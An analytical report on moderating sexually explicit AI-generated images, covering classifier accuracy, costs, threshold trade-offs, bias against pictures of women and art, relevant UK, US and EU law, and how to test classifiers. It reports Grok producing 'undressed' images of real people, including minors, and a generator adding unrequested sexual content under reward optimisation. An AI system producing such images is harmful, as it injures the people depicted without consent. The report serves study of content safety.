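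The company that runs an image generator can inspect a picture while the generator is still making it, as well as reading the user's prompt. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) detected harmful requests by inspecting unfinished images in *Seeing It Before It Happens*.

Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, a network uses the prompt to predict the noise in the current picture. In one study, researchers gave the prediction from step 5 of 50 to a small classifier trained on 1,400 harmful prompts from seven categories and 1,400 captions of ordinary photographs. The classifier's accuracy was 92.45%, averaged over plainly worded and disguised harmful requests. An operator could use it to stop generation early and save most of the computation.

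The comparison with other tools may overstate this classifier's advantage. OpenAI's Moderation API, working from the prompts, had an accuracy of 61.8%, but it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about 91% of the time, so a better threshold might have removed much of the gap. The harmful prompts and the photograph captions may also differ in writing style, which would make them easier to separate. The team tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5, so an operator with another generator would probably have to train a new classifier on that generator's predictions.

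An operator can also add a prompt check to an existing image classifier. OpenAI measured the effect of this for ChatGPT Images 2.0, in which a separate classifier checks prompts before the image monitor checks the pictures. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that broke its rules, and calculated total recall with both checks on. It tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons and can search the web before making an image.

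| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke policy | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Recall of the image monitor | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of the two together | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The prompt check reduced the number of missed images from 87 to 27 in standard mode and from 107 to 58 in thinking mode, with no change to the image monitor. Adding such a check may cost an operator less than building a new detector. However, the results cover every policy category, not only sexual content, and OpenAI doesn't report how many acceptable images or requests the two checks blocked.

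OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into acceptable images, so a much smaller share of its pictures broke the rules. The remaining violations may have been less obvious and harder to catch, so the monitor's lower recall in thinking mode doesn't necessarily mean it had become less accurate.

### Giving a vision-language model a written policy

A company can give a general vision-language model a written rule, test the model on labelled images and revise the wording where the model makes mistakes. This approach needs no training images, but it needs a test set that includes both photographs and generated images. It is most useful when the rule has changed, because the company can rewrite the rule instead of relabelling its training images.

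However, even current models often fail to apply a policy as written. Specialised training may help. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a model that learned to recognise unsafe content before learning to apply policies. It generalised better across different policies than earlier fine-tuned models, although the benchmark came from the same paper.

In August 2026, NVIDIA released one of the most recent models of this type, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026). It is a general model with about 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to take text, an image and an optional policy. It can give a verdict immediately or after writing out its reasoning. With custom policies, its average F1 was 0.85 either way, so the explanations did not make it more accurate on average, though they may help a human reviewer.

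A new detector, such as Nemotron, may still have learned mostly from photographs. In the human-labelled part of its training data, 99% of the images are photographs or text on a plain background. Singh and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the synthetic images in earlier safety datasets were often blurry and low in resolution. Nemotron may nonetheless handle generated images well. On two tests that the team says rely heavily on synthetic images, its average F1 was 0.81, against 0.68 for the general model it was built from. But those tests combine images with written requests, and the paper has no separate result for sexually explicit generated images.

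### What a vision-language model costs

Cost used to be a strong argument against these models. Qu and colleagues spent about $20 and 50 minutes classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V. They considered it impractical for large collections. Open models are now much cheaper. The table uses the times that Panchal and colleagues and Singh and colleagues measured and assumes, for illustration, that a graphics processor costs $1 an hour and handles one image at a time.

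| Model | Time per image | Cost per 1,000 images | Processors needed for a million images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freepik (small classifier) | 15.5 ms | $0.004 | 0.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 76 ms | $0.02 | 0.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 118 ms | $0.03 | 1.4 |
| *ShieldGemma 2* | 1,136 ms | $0.32 | 13 |
| LlavaGuard | 4,138 ms | $1.15 | 48 |

These figures are rough. The two teams may have used different hardware, and Song and colleagues timed *ShieldGemma 2* at 134 milliseconds, more than eight times faster than in this table. For comparison, hosted moderation services charge roughly $1 per 1,000 images at modest volumes. At these prices, a company that checks its own generator's output can probably afford to run a vision-language model on every image. A large platform might still prefer a small classifier for most uploads.

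A platform could also combine the two by running Freepik's detector on every upload and sending the 5% with the least certain scores to *ShieldGemma 2*. The average time would be about 72 milliseconds per image, even with the slower of the two timings. However, the larger model would never receive an explicit image that the smaller one had confidently given a low score. If the smaller model misses generated images in this way, the platform has to fix that model first.

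### Whether a new detector would last

One objection to building a new detector is that it will become outdated too. For example, nearly all the generated images in PerspectiveVision's training data came from Stable Diffusion. A company that installed it to replace an older detector could soon be using it on images from generators that work quite differently.

Safety classifiers may lose accuracy more slowly than synthetic-image detectors, because they don't depend on the traces that a particular generator leaves. But new generators change which styles people use and how often borderline images appear, and either change could increase errors. None of the tests described here ran one safety classifier on the same content from several generations of image models, so they don't show how often a classifier would need replacing.

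Retraining a classifier regularly is a better response to this uncertainty than replacing it once. Regular retraining greatly improved most of the synthetic-image detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested. It could also work for safety classifiers, although they have a different task. OpenAI reports that it has continuously improved its image monitor with new training since it released image generation in GPT-4o.

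A classifier retrained only on the newest images may get worse on photographs or on pictures from older generators, so the company should keep some of both in the training data. It should also keep a fixed test set for each and compare every new version with the last on these sets. Retraining also changes the classifier's scores, so the old threshold may be wrong for the new version, and the company will have to set it again.

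## Blocking too much and blocking too little

The fifth premise is that a new detector's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The main benefit would be catching more explicit AI-generated images. Its value depends on how much harm a missed image does and how many acceptable images the platform blocks. A children's service and an art site could reasonably disagree about whether the same detector, with the same error rates, was worth buying.

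### When to flag an image

Suppose an image has probability p of being explicit. Let C_FN be the cost of missing an explicit image and C_FP the cost of flagging an acceptable one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the platform lets the image through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. If it flags the image, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

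which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the platform should flag images that are more than 50% likely to be explicit. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag anything above 1/11, or about 9%, even though most images just above that limit are acceptable. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, it should flag only images above 80%.

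The rule requires accurate probabilities, and a classifier's raw scores may not be accurate probabilities. A photograph and a generated image could both score 0.3 when the photograph has a 5% chance of being explicit and the generated image has a 30% chance. At a limit of 9%, the platform should flag only the generated image, but a single score threshold would flag both or neither.

A company that considers only moderators' wages, fines and lost customers will usually choose a different limit from one that also considers the harm to a person shown in a fake nude picture it failed to remove.

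### A million uploads

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 images, of which 20,000 are explicit. Of those, 14,000 are photographs and 6,000 are AI-generated. The platform's classifier catches 95% of the explicit photographs and 80% of the explicit generated images, and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable images. It therefore misses 1,900 explicit images (700 photographs and 1,200 generated images) and wrongly flags 9,800 acceptable ones.

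The platform could lower the threshold. Suppose this raises recall to 98% on photographs and 95% on generated images, and the false positive rate to 3%. Misses fall to 580, but false alarms rise to 29,400. The platform catches 1,320 more explicit images and wrongly flags 19,600 more acceptable ones, about 15 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

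Most of the extra false alarms come from photographs. Suppose a tenth of the acceptable uploads are generated and the false positive rates are the same for both kinds of image. Lowering the threshold only for generated images would then catch 900 more explicit images and add 1,960 false alarms, or about two for each additional explicit image caught. Lowering it for photographs would add 42 false alarms for each one caught.

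A detector that better separates explicit images from acceptable ones could catch more explicit images without raising more false alarms. Suppose a new detector catches 95% of explicit images of both kinds and still wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable ones. The table compares the options, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm.

| Option | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 30 |
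|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 1,900 | 9,800 | 28,800 | 66,800 |
| Lower threshold for every upload | 580 | 29,400 | 35,200 | 46,800 |
| Lower threshold for generated images only | 1,000 | 11,760 | 21,760 | 41,760 |
| New detector | 1,000 | 9,800 | 19,800 | 39,800 |

With a miss weighted at 10, lowering the threshold for every upload is worse than doing nothing. The new detector is the best option in both columns. A separate threshold for generated images gives most of the same improvement, but the platform has to know which uploads are generated.

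The fifth premise depends partly on how many uploads a platform receives. If each missed image costs the platform $5, catching 900 more per million uploads saves $4,500. Suppose the new detector costs $200,000 to build and test and $500 per million uploads to run, a plausible figure for a vision-language model. The platform would then save a net $4,000 per million uploads and recover the $200,000 after 50 million uploads. A large platform might receive that many in a day, while a small forum might never reach that number.

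Either of two changes to the example would reverse the result. If only 600 of the explicit uploads were generated, the new detector would catch 90 more of them, worth $450, which is less than it costs to run. If the platform could get the same improvement by retraining its existing classifier for $20,000, spending the other $180,000 on a new detector would need some other justification. The fifth premise therefore can't be judged separately from the fourth, because the new detector should be compared with the best cheap repair, not with leaving the classifier as it is.

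### Whose acceptable images get blocked

False alarms affect some users more than others. Leu and colleagues tested LAION's detector, Stable Diffusion's filter and NSFW-CNN, a single network trained on labelled pictures. They ran all three on pictures of people that they assumed were acceptable, so every flag counted as an error. They used 11,106 web pictures from a collection of captioned images and 11,628 pictures from MSCOCO, a collection of mostly everyday scenes. Earlier projects had labelled the apparent gender of the people in the pictures, and the team used only those in which everyone had the same label.

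| Classifier | Web pictures: women | Web pictures: men | Everyday scenes: women | Everyday scenes: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's detector wrongly flagged nearly one in five web pictures of women but fewer than one in a hundred pictures of men. Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. Web pictures of women may include more swimwear and underwear, which could explain part of the gap. But the detector was also about six times as likely to flag women as men in the everyday scenes, where that explanation is weaker.

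To find out what caused the flags, the team covered random parts of each picture and measured how the score changed. For LAION's detector, the face mattered most in almost every picture they examined. In one, a woman's face contributed more to the score than the bare torso of the man beside her. Stable Diffusion's filter was more erratic and flagged some pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts. Both seem to rely on the kind of shortcuts that can also cause errors on generated images, although the audit didn't include any.

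The gaps by skin tone and age are less certain. LAION's detector flagged 8.4% of web pictures of people with lighter skin and 1.9% of those of people with darker skin, but the lighter group had about eight times as many pictures. It also flagged 12.3% of pictures of people who appeared to be 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% for those who appeared to be 30 to 64.

These results affect which fix to choose. If women and men appeared equally often in uploads, and the false alarms from a lower threshold were split between them as in the everyday scenes, about 17,000 of the 19,600 extra false alarms in the upload example would be pictures of women. The average false positive rate would not show this disparity.

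Filtering training data has a similar effect. The labelled web pictures contained 1.75 pictures of men for every picture of women. Removing everything that LAION's detector flagged would raise the ratio to about 2.1. A generator trained on the remaining pictures would have fewer examples of women to learn from.

The 2024 audit covers classifiers that were already old, so it can't show how current commercial tools treat women, and there seems to be no comparable audit of those tools. The closest recent work is from April 2026. *Bias at the End of the Score* examined reward models, which developers use to steer a generator towards pictures people prefer. The researchers adjusted generated pictures to score well on one such model, PickScore, and then ran a safety classifier on them. The share it flagged rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones.

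That difference could come from a safety classifier that is biased against pictures of women, or from pictures that had become more sexual. The researchers also measured exposed skin, which increased 2.3 times as much for female subjects, so at least some of the change was in the pictures. A company that runs a generator therefore can't conclude that its filter is biased just because it flags women more often. The generator may be adding sexual content that the user didn't request, and a more lenient filter would let it through.

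### Art that looks like pornography to a classifier

Over-blocking also removes work by artists who depict the body. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) examines 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms removed between 2016 and 2023. The artists had given them to Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against the removal of art online. The paper compares these works with 3,173 nudes from the online encyclopedia WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit.

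They tested NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2 and Private Detector, a classifier from the dating company Bumble. They also tried a method based on CLIP that labelled each picture by how closely it matched five phrases for artistic nudity, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography. The table shows the share of each collection that each method flagged.

| Pictures | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector | CLIP with ten phrases |
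|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% | 15.3% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% | 2.1% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% | 82.8% |

Private Detector flagged the least art of the three existing classifiers, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. As Riccio and colleagues point out, it was more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at recognising art. The CLIP method flagged less art than Private Detector and caught more pornography, so it separated the two better. Compared with NudeNet, though, it only offers a different balance. It would let through 19 more of every 100 removed artworks, but also 13 more of every 100 pornographic pictures.

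These rates don't apply to art in general. The 143 works were a sample of art that platforms had already removed, so they were probably harder to classify than most art. The team also counted all artistic nudity as acceptable, although many platforms prohibit some of it.

After the team retrained the three classifiers on WikiArt nudes and pornography, all three judged more than 95% of both correctly. But they still flagged about 40% of the removed contemporary art, and Private Detector's rate rose from 21.5% to 42.1%. About two thirds of those works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, whereas the WikiArt collection leans towards older paintings. A company that retrains a classifier on generated images could have the same problem if its examples are mostly anime and its users mostly make photorealistic portraits.

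### Sex education and lawful adult work

A classifier that flags a photograph showing how to check a breast for lumps has correctly detected nudity, but removing the photograph is still wrong if the platform's policy allows health education. Neither the gender audit nor the art study tested such material, and it is unclear how often platforms wrongly remove it.

Better recognition of AI-generated images would do little to reduce the wrongful blocking of medical and educational images. Whether an anatomical image is acceptable depends on its caption, the account that posted it and the intended audience, and this is as true of an AI-made illustration as of a textbook photograph. A platform could set a higher blocking threshold for known health organisations or send their flagged posts to a human reviewer. A vision-language model given a written policy could also take the caption into account,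 but current models still apply policy exceptions unreliably.

On a platform that bans nudity, people who make lawful adult content may lose clothed pictures that advertise their work as well as the explicit pictures that the platform is right to remove. On a platform that allows adult content behind an age check, a correct flag might only move an explicit picture behind that check, which harms them much less than removal. A performer could still lose an account, and the income that depends on it, because of a wrong decision about consent. Riccio and colleagues excluded sex workers' pictures from their study because they thought these needed separate research.

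### People shown without consent

Under-blocking does the most harm when the picture shows a real person who never agreed to it. In May, the *Statement* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, described lasting psychological, professional and personal effects on victims, made worse by the difficulty of getting pictures removed and the fear that they will reappear. The charity SWGfL, which runs a helpline for victims, estimates that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience such abuse each year, according to a September announcement by Ofcom (2026). The estimate covers authentic pictures as well as fakes.

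Other misses are much less serious. A wholly generated nude of an invented adult has no victim in the picture, although it may still upset someone who didn't want to see it or reach a child. C_FN is therefore an average over very different images. Suppose that 5% of missed images show a real person without consent and each does 1,000 times the harm of a false alarm, while the rest do twice the harm of one. The average cost of a miss is then

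0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 2 = 51.9

and the platform should flag anything with more than a 1.9% chance of being explicit. That would remove a great many beach photographs. Yet 96% of the average cost comes from one miss in twenty, and a classifier that measures only explicitness can't pick those out.

In such a case, tools aimed at the harmful images are likely to do more good per false alarm than a stricter safety classifier. Victims can report pictures or submit hashes of them, and a company can refuse requests to undress someone in a photograph. The classifier is still useful for pictures nobody has reported, particularly when the victim doesn't know they exist.

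### What went wrong with Grok

In late 2025, users of X found they could ask its chatbot, Grok, to make real people in photographs appear undressed. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by Simmons & Simmons, describes large numbers of these pictures on the platform, including some of minors. People often cite the episode as a failure of image moderation, but that leaves open whether a classifier misjudged the pictures or X's product allowed them.

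X's response suggests that the problem was mainly the product. Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026) reported that X first limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, which restricts who can use a feature but has no effect on a filter's accuracy. By 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that X would stop Grok "undressing" real people where this is illegal. RTTNews later reported that criticism from the UK government had led X to remove the function. Companies don't usually remove a function to fix a badly set classifier threshold.

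The research group AI Forensics studied posts from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Most nudity rules allow a picture of a woman in a bikini, so an accurate safety classifier would let it through. The abuse is that somebody took a stranger's photograph and had an AI model remove her clothes. X could have recognised that from the request and the original photograph.

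Some of Grok's more explicit pictures may have passed a filter that should have stopped them. This is an inference, because X has not published which filters it ran on the pictures or how they scored them. Ofcom's case was also still open as of the October update of its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), with no finding on whether X had failed to protect people from illegal content.

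Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could reach age-restricted pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed the problem, which Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. On the public evidence, the Grok case is a reason to control what image tools do with photographs of real people, but it is weak evidence that safety classifiers fail on generated images. A new detector that identified nudity perfectly would have stopped only some of the pictures.

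### How the law changes the costs

In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image shared without consent, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began enforcing this requirement on 19 May 2026. FTC guidance lists social media, messaging, image sharing and gaming platforms among the services covered. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms.

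The 48 hours start with a removal request, so a classifier that misses an image doesn't by itself put the platform in breach. The Act mainly changes what happens after a report, and according to Mondaq, it also protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Suppose a platform thinks that wrongly keeping a reported image carries a 1% chance of the full penalty, an expected cost of about $531, and that wrongly removing one costs it $20 in complaints and lost goodwill. By the cost rule, it should remove any reported image that is more than 3.6% likely to be non-consensual. This calculation leaves out the harm to people whose lawful pictures are removed.

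The UK has adopted a similar deadline with more protection for people who post lawful images. Section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) came into force on 29 June. DSIT's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a government memorandum written before the bill passed, says a platform need not remove an image if it considers that the image isn't a non-consensual intimate image, or that the report doesn't come from the person shown or someone acting for them. The memorandum gives malicious reports as one reason for this exception. People can also complain if a platform removes their posts as illegal. The removal duty includes copies that the platform identifies as substantially the same, so it may cover cropped or recompressed versions that fall outside the American wording.

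UK law also makes platforms responsible for images that nobody has reported. They must take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering intimate image abuse, and Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. This raises the cost of missing an image. But the measure Ofcom expected platforms to have in place by 30 September 2026 was hash matching or something equally effective, not a better classifier. A platform with a limited budget is therefore under legal pressure to install hash matching first.

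Other UK rules apply to making the images. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*, the offence took effect on 6 February 2026, a few weeks after the Grok pictures appeared. Sharing such images was already a crime. The law firm Osborne Clarke says in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) that the Crime and Policing Act adds offences for making or supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people.

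According to Osborne Clarke, the UK's Online Safety Act still doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it doesn't generate pornography. Ministers now have the power to close this gap. Until they do, a company that offers such a chatbot may have less legal reason than a social network to improve its filter.

Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that changes to the European Union's AI Act ban nudification apps, with enforcement starting in December 2026. Because such a rule covers what a product can do, a company that relied on an output filter to comply would have good reason to test the filter on altered photographs. If the filter missed one, the company's product could have done what the law forbids.

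### A generator, a general platform and an adult site

A generator's output filter can usually have a low threshold for blocking. A user whose harmless picture is blocked loses a few seconds and can try again, while a miss means the company itself has made and delivered an image that breaks its rules. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block any image with more than about a 2% chance of breaking the rules. Trying again helps less when the errors are systematic, because a prompt for a woman playing beach volleyball will produce another picture much like the blocked one. A swimwear designer might find the service useless even if the filter's overall false positive rate is low.

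A better detector could also help most here. If all 20,000 explicit images in the upload example were AI-generated, raising recall from 80% to 95% would catch 3,000 more of them instead of 900. The company would still have to check whether a lower threshold could achieve the same result.

On a general platform, most uploads are acceptable, so even a small rise in the false positive rate wrongly removes many posts. Losing a post also matters more than having a generator block a picture, because the post may be somebody's work or part of a conversation, and users can lose their accounts after repeated flags. If the platform removes images automatically, something like the 9% limit may be too low for a service used by artists but about right for one used by families. A lower limit is easier to defend if a person reviews doubtful images.

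An adult site allows explicit images, so it can't use a threshold for explicitness to decide what to remove. It needs to know whether the people shown are adults who agreed to publication, and whether the viewer is an adult. A nudity classifier with higher recall would not have prevented the two fines that Ofcom (2026) imposed on the provider of one such site in September: £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a request for information.

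The UK may soon require more of these sites. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives ministers a year to review the role of internet services in checking the age and consent of people shown in pornography. It also lets them impose duties on those services, including duties that apply when someone withdraws consent. Records of age and consent would matter more than a safety classifier, though a classifier could help a site find explicit pictures that lack them.

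### When human review helps

Human review softens the trade-off because a false alarm then takes up a moderator's time instead of removing someone's post. Let C_R be the cost of reviewing one image, and suppose for now that reviewers are always right. Review has a lower expected cost than letting an image through when p is above C_R / C_FN, and a lower expected cost than blocking it automatically when p is below 1 − C_R / C_FP.

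Suppose that a platform assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong removal, 10 to a miss and 0.1 to a review. To minimize its expected loss, it should let through images with less than a 1% chance of being explicit, block those above 90% and send the rest to a reviewer. Without reviewers, it should block everything above 9%. If the loss from a review were 0.95, review would be the best choice only for images with a chance both above 9.5% and below 5%. No image meets both conditions, so the platform should make every decision automatically.

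In the upload example, the lower threshold flags 48,820 images, compared with 27,900 at the current one. At 30 seconds per image, reviewers would need about 174 hours to check the additional images and would find 1,320 more explicit ones, or roughly one every eight minutes. Some platforms would pay for that review, especially if they expected many of those explicit images to be sexual deepfakes.

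Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly removed 10% of the acceptable images they received, the lower threshold would still cause 2,940 wrongful removals, though that is far fewer than 29,400. The work can also harm reviewers. Leu and colleagues cite research showing that inspecting many disturbing images damages annotators' mental health, and a platform could easily leave this harm out of C_R.

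The time available for a decision limits where human review is possible. Users expect an image generator to return a picture within seconds, so the filter has to decide alone, and people can only hear appeals or check samples afterwards. A platform has longer, but it must choose whether to show a doubtful upload while it awaits review. Hiding it delays a harmless holiday picture by a few hours, but showing it gives other users time to save copies of a deepfake, which will remain after the platform removes the original.

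## What evidence would justify retraining or replacing a classifier

To decide whether to replace its classifier, a platform can run its own test with a few thousand images. The test should show whether the classifier makes more errors on generated images and, if it does, which repair brings the error rate back down. Published tests aren't enough for this decision because they use other people's images and definitions, and the most complete one compares a gallery of AI art with a general collection of web pictures.

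### Matching the images

The test works best with pairs of images, one a photograph and one generated, that show the same content in the same pose and style. If the classifier catches the photograph and misses the generated image, AI generation is the most likely cause. Without matched pairs, a platform could blame AI generation for errors caused by a painted style or by furniture partly hiding the figures.

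*SFLD* (2025), a paper on synthetic-image detectors, describes a way to make closely matched pairs of real and generated images. The method runs a diffusion generator backwards from a photograph to find the noise that would have produced it, then runs the generator forwards again. The result looks nearly the same as the photograph but carries the generator's traces. For explicit images, the photographs should show adults who agreed to both the test and the copying, since making a fake intimate image without consent can be a crime. A platform can't lawfully build a test like this for CSAM.

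Near-copies of photographs leave out everything users choose when they write a prompt. A classifier might handle them perfectly and still miss the poses and lighting that people usually ask for. The platform should therefore add a second set of images, generated from written descriptions of the photographs. If it receives many painted or drawn images, it should compare those with art made by people.

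Several people should check that each pair matches in style. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study of moderation tools, rater agreement was 0.85 on sexual content but only 0.46 on how realistic a picture looked.

The test also needs acceptable images, including difficult ones such as beach photographs and medical pictures. Giakoumoglou and colleagues generated harmless pictures from news captions and had the original news photographs, but used the photographs only to compare image quality. Running the moderation tools on both sets would have shown whether harmless generated images cause more false alarms than real photographs.

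### Generators, labels and a fixed false positive rate

The platform should test its classifier on images from several generators, including some released after the classifier was trained, because results from one generator might reflect a quirk of that generator. Otherwise it could conclude that the classifier copes with generated images in general when it copes only with familiar ones. Research on synthetic-image detectors already uses this kind of test. Zhang and colleagues followed a benchmark in which every detector is trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and tested on images from other generators.

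People should label the images under the platform's own policy, without knowing what the classifier decided. If the labels come from a stricter policy, the platform will count correct decisions as misses. Using other classifiers as judges is cheaper but unreliable. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four automated judges on 1.5 million web photographs and on generated images, and reports that they agreed much less closely on the generated images.

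Even on photographs, most of that agreement was about which pictures were safe. The four judges flagged 0.94%, 1.07%, 1.18% and 3.38% of the photographs, which adds up to 6.57%. Together they flagged 6.1% of the photographs, so at most about 8% of the flagged photographs can have had flags from more than one judge. This is partly because the judges don't all cover the same kinds of harm, but a platform would still get very different results depending on which judge it used as its standard.

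Finally, the platform should compare recall on photographs and generated images at the same false positive rate. Suppose that, at its current threshold, the classifier catches 90% of explicit photographs and flags 1% of acceptable ones, while it catches 92% of explicit generated images and flags 6% of acceptable ones. It may be worse at telling explicit from acceptable images when they are generated, even though its recall on them is slightly higher.

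The platform finds the score that 1% of acceptable photographs exceed and the score that 1% of acceptable generated images exceed, then measures recall using each score as the threshold. It should also keep the results at the current threshold, because they show what is happening to users now.

Measuring a false positive rate of 1% takes many acceptable images. With 1,000, only about ten will score above the threshold, and the true rate could be from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. With 200, the estimate would depend on about two images.

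### How many explicit images the test needs

Suppose recall is 90% on photographs, and the platform wants to know if it falls to 80% on generated images. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if there is one. (Statisticians call these the 5% level and 80% power.) For two separate groups of explicit images, the number needed in each is approximately

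n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

or about 200 explicit images per group. A fall to 70% would take only about 60 per group, but a fall to 85% would take about 680. Small samples leave a lot of room for chance. Giakoumoglou and colleagues had about 184 sexual images, and their estimate of 30.4% recall for OpenAI's tool has a 95% confidence interval from 24.0% to 37.6%.

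The platform needs about 200 explicit images from each generator to test the classifier on each one separately. Five such tests would have up to a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the classifier were equally good on all five generators. Using a 1% significance level for each test keeps that chance below 5%, but requires about 290 images per generator.

The lack of a statistically significant fall in recall doesn't mean that recall is unchanged. With 200 explicit images per group, recalls of 90% and 86% would not differ significantly, but the true fall could be as large as 10 points. The platform should decide before testing how large a fall it could tolerate, then check that the confidence interval rules out anything larger. Ruling out a fall of 5 points takes about 560 explicit images per group if true recall is 90% in both groups.

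### How pairs change the calculation

The formula above assumes that the photographs and the generated images are unrelated. With matched pairs, the platform should instead count what happened to each pair, as in this made-up result for 200 pairs:

| | Generated image caught | Generated image missed |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph caught | 156 | 24 |
| Photograph missed | 4 | 16 |

Recall is 90% on the photographs and 80% on the generated images. The 172 pairs in which the classifier treated both images alike say nothing about which kind is harder. The evidence comes from the other 28, which split 24 to 4. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, computes

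(24 − 4)² / (24 + 4) = 14.3

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A test that ignored the pairing would give 7.8 for the same recalls, which is weaker evidence. If the classifier usually gave different results for the two images in a pair as rarely as it did here, the platform would need only about 110 pairs to detect the fall in recall, compared with 200 images per group without pairing. If matching made no difference to whether the classifier treated two images alike, the platform would still need about 200 pairs.

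Several versions of one photograph don't count as several independent pairs. Qu and colleagues tested 153 altered images, made up of nine versions of each of 17 originals. If one original is unusually easy to classify, a classifier will probably do well on all nine versions, so the effective sample size is closer to 17 than to 153.

### Measuring recall on live uploads

The matched test shows whether AI generation causes errors, but the platform has to sample real uploads to estimate how many explicit images it misses in a week.

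Reviewing flagged images measures only precision. If reviewers confirm 65 of 100 flags, precision is about 65%, whether the classifier caught nearly every explicit image or only a tenth of them. To estimate recall, people also have to review images that the classifier passed. A classifier can also have high accuracy but low recall. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tested a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million online comments. It was nearly 95% accurate but caught only about a third of the toxic ones.

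A European Union law requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but doesn't define "accuracy", so a platform could report 95% accuracy for a filter like this one. Wei and colleagues argue that the term should mean precision and recall, which would also make published reports more useful to anyone choosing a classifier.

Random sampling is expensive because misses are rare. In the earlier example of a million uploads, the classifier flagged 27,900 images, of which 18,100 were explicit, and passed 972,100, of which 1,900 were explicit. About 0.2% of the unflagged images are therefore explicit, and reviewing 10,000 of them would find about 20. At ten seconds each, that takes 28 hours. Scaling up from 20 gives an estimated 1,944 misses and

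recall = 18,100 / (18,100 + 1,944) = 90%

With only 20 misses in the sample, true recall could be anywhere from about 86% to 94%. Recall on generated images alone would be even less certain. With about 12 of those misses, it could be anywhere from 70% to 89%, and reviewers would also have to work out which images were AI-generated.

A smaller sample can be misleading. If reviewers checked 1,000 unflagged images and found nothing explicit, up to 0.37% of all unflagged images could still be explicit, and recall could be as low as 83%.

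Wei and colleagues aimed to estimate the rate of missed content to within 20% of its true value. At a rate of 0.2%, this would take about 48,000 random reviews. To need fewer reviews, they use a second classifier to score the unflagged items and group them by score. People review a few items from each group, then review more from the groups where the labels vary most. The final estimate weights each group by its size. In their test on comments, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

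Suppose a second classifier scores unflagged uploads, and the highest-scoring tenth contains 80% of the misses. If the platform splits 10,000 human reviews equally between that tenth and the rest, its estimate of the miss rate will be about as precise as one from 19,000 random reviews. A poor second classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided people make the final judgement and review some images from every group. If the second classifier also gives explicit generated images low scores, a platform that reviewed only high-scoring images would never find them.

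*Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) describes a related method that uses a small labelled sample to estimate how likely an image with a given score is to break the rules. The platform can then apply these estimates to the scores of all its uploads. It would need separate estimates for photographs and generated images if the same score corresponded to a different likelihood for each.

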